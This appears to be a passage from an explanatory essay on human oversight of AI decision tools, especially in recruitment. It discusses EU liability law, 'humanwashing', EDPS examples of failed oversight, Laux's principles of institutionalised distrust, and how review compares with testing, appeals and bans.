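The directive does much less for a rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. An applicant who suffers discrimination or loses income without such damage cannot claim under it, and has to rely on equality law, the GDPR or national liability rules. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates'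 *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

Even injured people may have to wait for the new rules, because governments have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law. By June, only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. Products already on the market generally remain under the old 1985 directive.

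National labour law also limits what an employee might have to pay. Under Article 7:661 of the Dutch Civil Code, employees generally do not have to compensate their employer for damage they cause at work unless they acted intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. German labour courts divide the loss according to fault. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the loss for gross negligence or intent. A recruiter who misses an error because she has 68 seconds per file would therefore probably owe her employer little or nothing.

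These rules do not protect her from a warning, a lost promotion or a prosecution. Elish's argument is stronger here, as the Uber crash in Arizona shows. According to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame because she had been watching a television show. But the car's self-driving mode had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

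### When a human presence only reassures

A supplier can advertise a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are. "Human in the loop" makes more sense in robotics, where an operator can see what the machine does and correct it, so information travels in a loop. A recruiter, by contrast, seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

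Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. This is a demanding comparison, because a recruiter with an AI tool might do worse than the tool alone and still do better than she would without it. But the result shows that adding a person doesn't automatically improve a system. When the AI was better than the person, the combination also tended to do worse than the AI alone, so improving a tool may leave its overseer with less to contribute.

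*Humanwashing* gives buyers a set of questions to ask suppliers. Does the person help to train the system or take part in its decisions? What effect does this have, and what evidence is there for it? A supplier who replies only that "a recruiter always makes the final decision" has not described the effect or given evidence for it. The paper does not measure how many suppliers' claims are empty.

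Buyers can also deceive themselves. Privacy-Web reports that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found organisations relying on human intervention even though they knew it did not guarantee respect for fundamental rights. The EDPS's 2025 briefing lists twelve mistaken assumptions about the technology, the people who supervise it and how the two interact. Five of them follow, with the cases it gives.

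| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's health service used, missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant |
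| People will make up for a system's faults | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge them |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence |

The EDPS cases show that human oversight can fail for several unrelated reasons, and that correcting one of them may not be enough. Training would have helped the Basque judges, for example, but not an oncologist with no time to check Watson's advice. The cases don't show how often oversight fails, because the EDPS chose ones that went wrong.

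Green shares the EDPS's view that a system which needs frequent intervention is unfit for use. He argues that an agency should improve such an algorithm or, if it cannot, stop using it.

Other official guidance seems to imply the opposite. Green notes that European and British data protection authorities have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. An employer could therefore face criticism whether its reviewers override the tool rarely or often. The two positions are compatible if authorities also look at the tool's errors. Reviewers who rarely override a good tool should be able to show that they considered its outputs, and a tool needs repair if reviewers rightly reverse one in five of its outputs.

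The EDPS does not say how often a human can need to intervene before it is too often, which presumably depends on the harm. One necessary intervention in fifty would be alarming for a forklift's automatic brakes, but might be tolerable for a tool that sorts applications if a recruiter reads them all anyway.

### What a person can add

According to *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025), designers of early automated decision systems in the 1960s and 1970s tried to keep people out of them because they considered human intervention inefficient or inconsistent. They changed their minds after several prominent systems failed. The case for oversight therefore began with the weaknesses of automation, and those weaknesses remain even if human overseers have weaknesses too.

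A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, argues that the AI Act assumes "almost superhuman" overseers who can monitor a system, detect its faults, interpret its outputs and decide when to stop it. This objection would be decisive if oversight were the Act's only safeguard, but it is meant mainly for the risks that the Act's other requirements leave. For example, a recruiter should not have to discover that the provider of her CV tool never tested it on women's applications.

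People are also useful when something happens that no designer foresaw. Say a fire destroys a college's records, and the college starts confirming its graduates' qualifications by letter. A tool that looks for certificate numbers might mark them all as unqualified, while a recruiter could read one letter, phone the college and correct the results for the whole group. This ability is one of the best reasons to keep a person involved, but experiments provide little evidence about it because researchers can only plant errors they have thought of.

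Oversight also keeps decisions open to challenge. Green doubts that a right to human review after a decision achieves much, because the people harmed have to know about the right, request a review and then wait. These obstacles are a good reason not to rely on review alone, but they hardly justify abolishing it.

Correcting errors and hearing objections are different jobs. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want the human to play and regulate the person and the machine as one system. The EDPS cites their warning that combining the two carelessly can produce "the worst of both worlds", for example when a slow reviewer delays a fast system and adds their own biases. A recruiter who corrects errors needs to see the file before the rejection goes out, while one who hears objections needs to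 speak to the applicant afterwards and preferably should not have made the decision. If a law requires only "human involvement", employers don't have to provide either the earlier review or the later conversation.

### Checking the overseers

Laws can also allow for the possibility that overseers will be careless, biased or too loyal to their employer. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, calls this approach "institutionalised distrust" in a 2023 paper on the AI Act. It borrows from the theory of democracy, in which citizens can trust a government more if its institutions are built to catch abuses. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

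- organisations justify in writing why they need the system and what they expect from it;
- supervisors serve limited terms or rotate;
- several people or bodies share the decisions;
- each body has a narrow mandate;
- people can challenge the system and its oversight in court;
- organisations disclose how oversight works and what tests of it have found.

A large employer could have someone from another department audit its recruiters and replace that auditor every two years. A firm with one personnel officer could not do this and would need outside help. When reviewers share decisions, the second will probably repeat the first one's bias if they all put the company's interests above fairness, as many of those the Joint Research Centre interviewed did. The EDPS raises this problem too, and Laux accepts that his principles cannot guarantee a risk-free system.

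Laux and Green both want organisations to justify their systems and publish evidence. Green focuses more on the decision to adopt a system, and Laux more on checks while it is in use. A law could require scrutiny at both stages, because a reviewer who does well in a trial may become careless a year later.

### What other safeguards can do

Several other measures can prevent or correct the harm that legislators expect overseers to deal with.

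| Measure | What it can do that an overseer cannot | What an overseer can do that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Remove a fault from all later decisions | Correct today's decision before anyone has found the cause |
| Testing before use | Reveal errors in thousands of cases before they harm anyone | Respond to a situation the test did not include |
| Group-level monitoring | Reveal a disadvantage that no single file shows | Act before a decision takes effect |
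| Appeals | Bring in facts that only the affected person knows | Help people who do not know that something went wrong |
| Ban | Prevent a use that is wrong even when the system is accurate | Keep a useful system in operation and deal with its exceptions |

Redesign and testing should be the main safeguards against faults that affect many people in the same way. If a tool misreads every CV with two columns, a programmer can fix the error once, while recruiters would have to notice it in each one. Overseers are more useful for rare cases that differ from one another, provided they have information the tool lacks and enough time to act.

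Appeals help only the people who file them. If a tool wrongly rejects 100 applicants, five appeal and four succeed, the other 96 still lose their chance of an interview. An overseer who caught 60% of the errors would help 60 of the 100, but only if she read every rejected application, including the correctly rejected ones. Appeals cost less and bring in new facts, so an employer has reason to offer them even if its overseers are good.

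Some harm occurs before an overseer or an appeal can prevent it. The EDPS mentions systems that select people for arrest or search. If police stop someone because of a false match, the stop itself harms that person, even if an officer notices the mistake and releases them. Sampling and statistics would come even later, so the only effective protection is to use a system that rarely makes such mistakes, or not to use one at all.

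A ban is the right response when a system's purpose is unacceptable. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, and Green says the same of police facial recognition. He adds that better oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to the quality control. But a ban also removes a system's benefits. If AI had been banned from breast screening because radiologists sometimes follow its mistakes, radiologists in the Swedish trial would have missed the extra cancers it helped them find.
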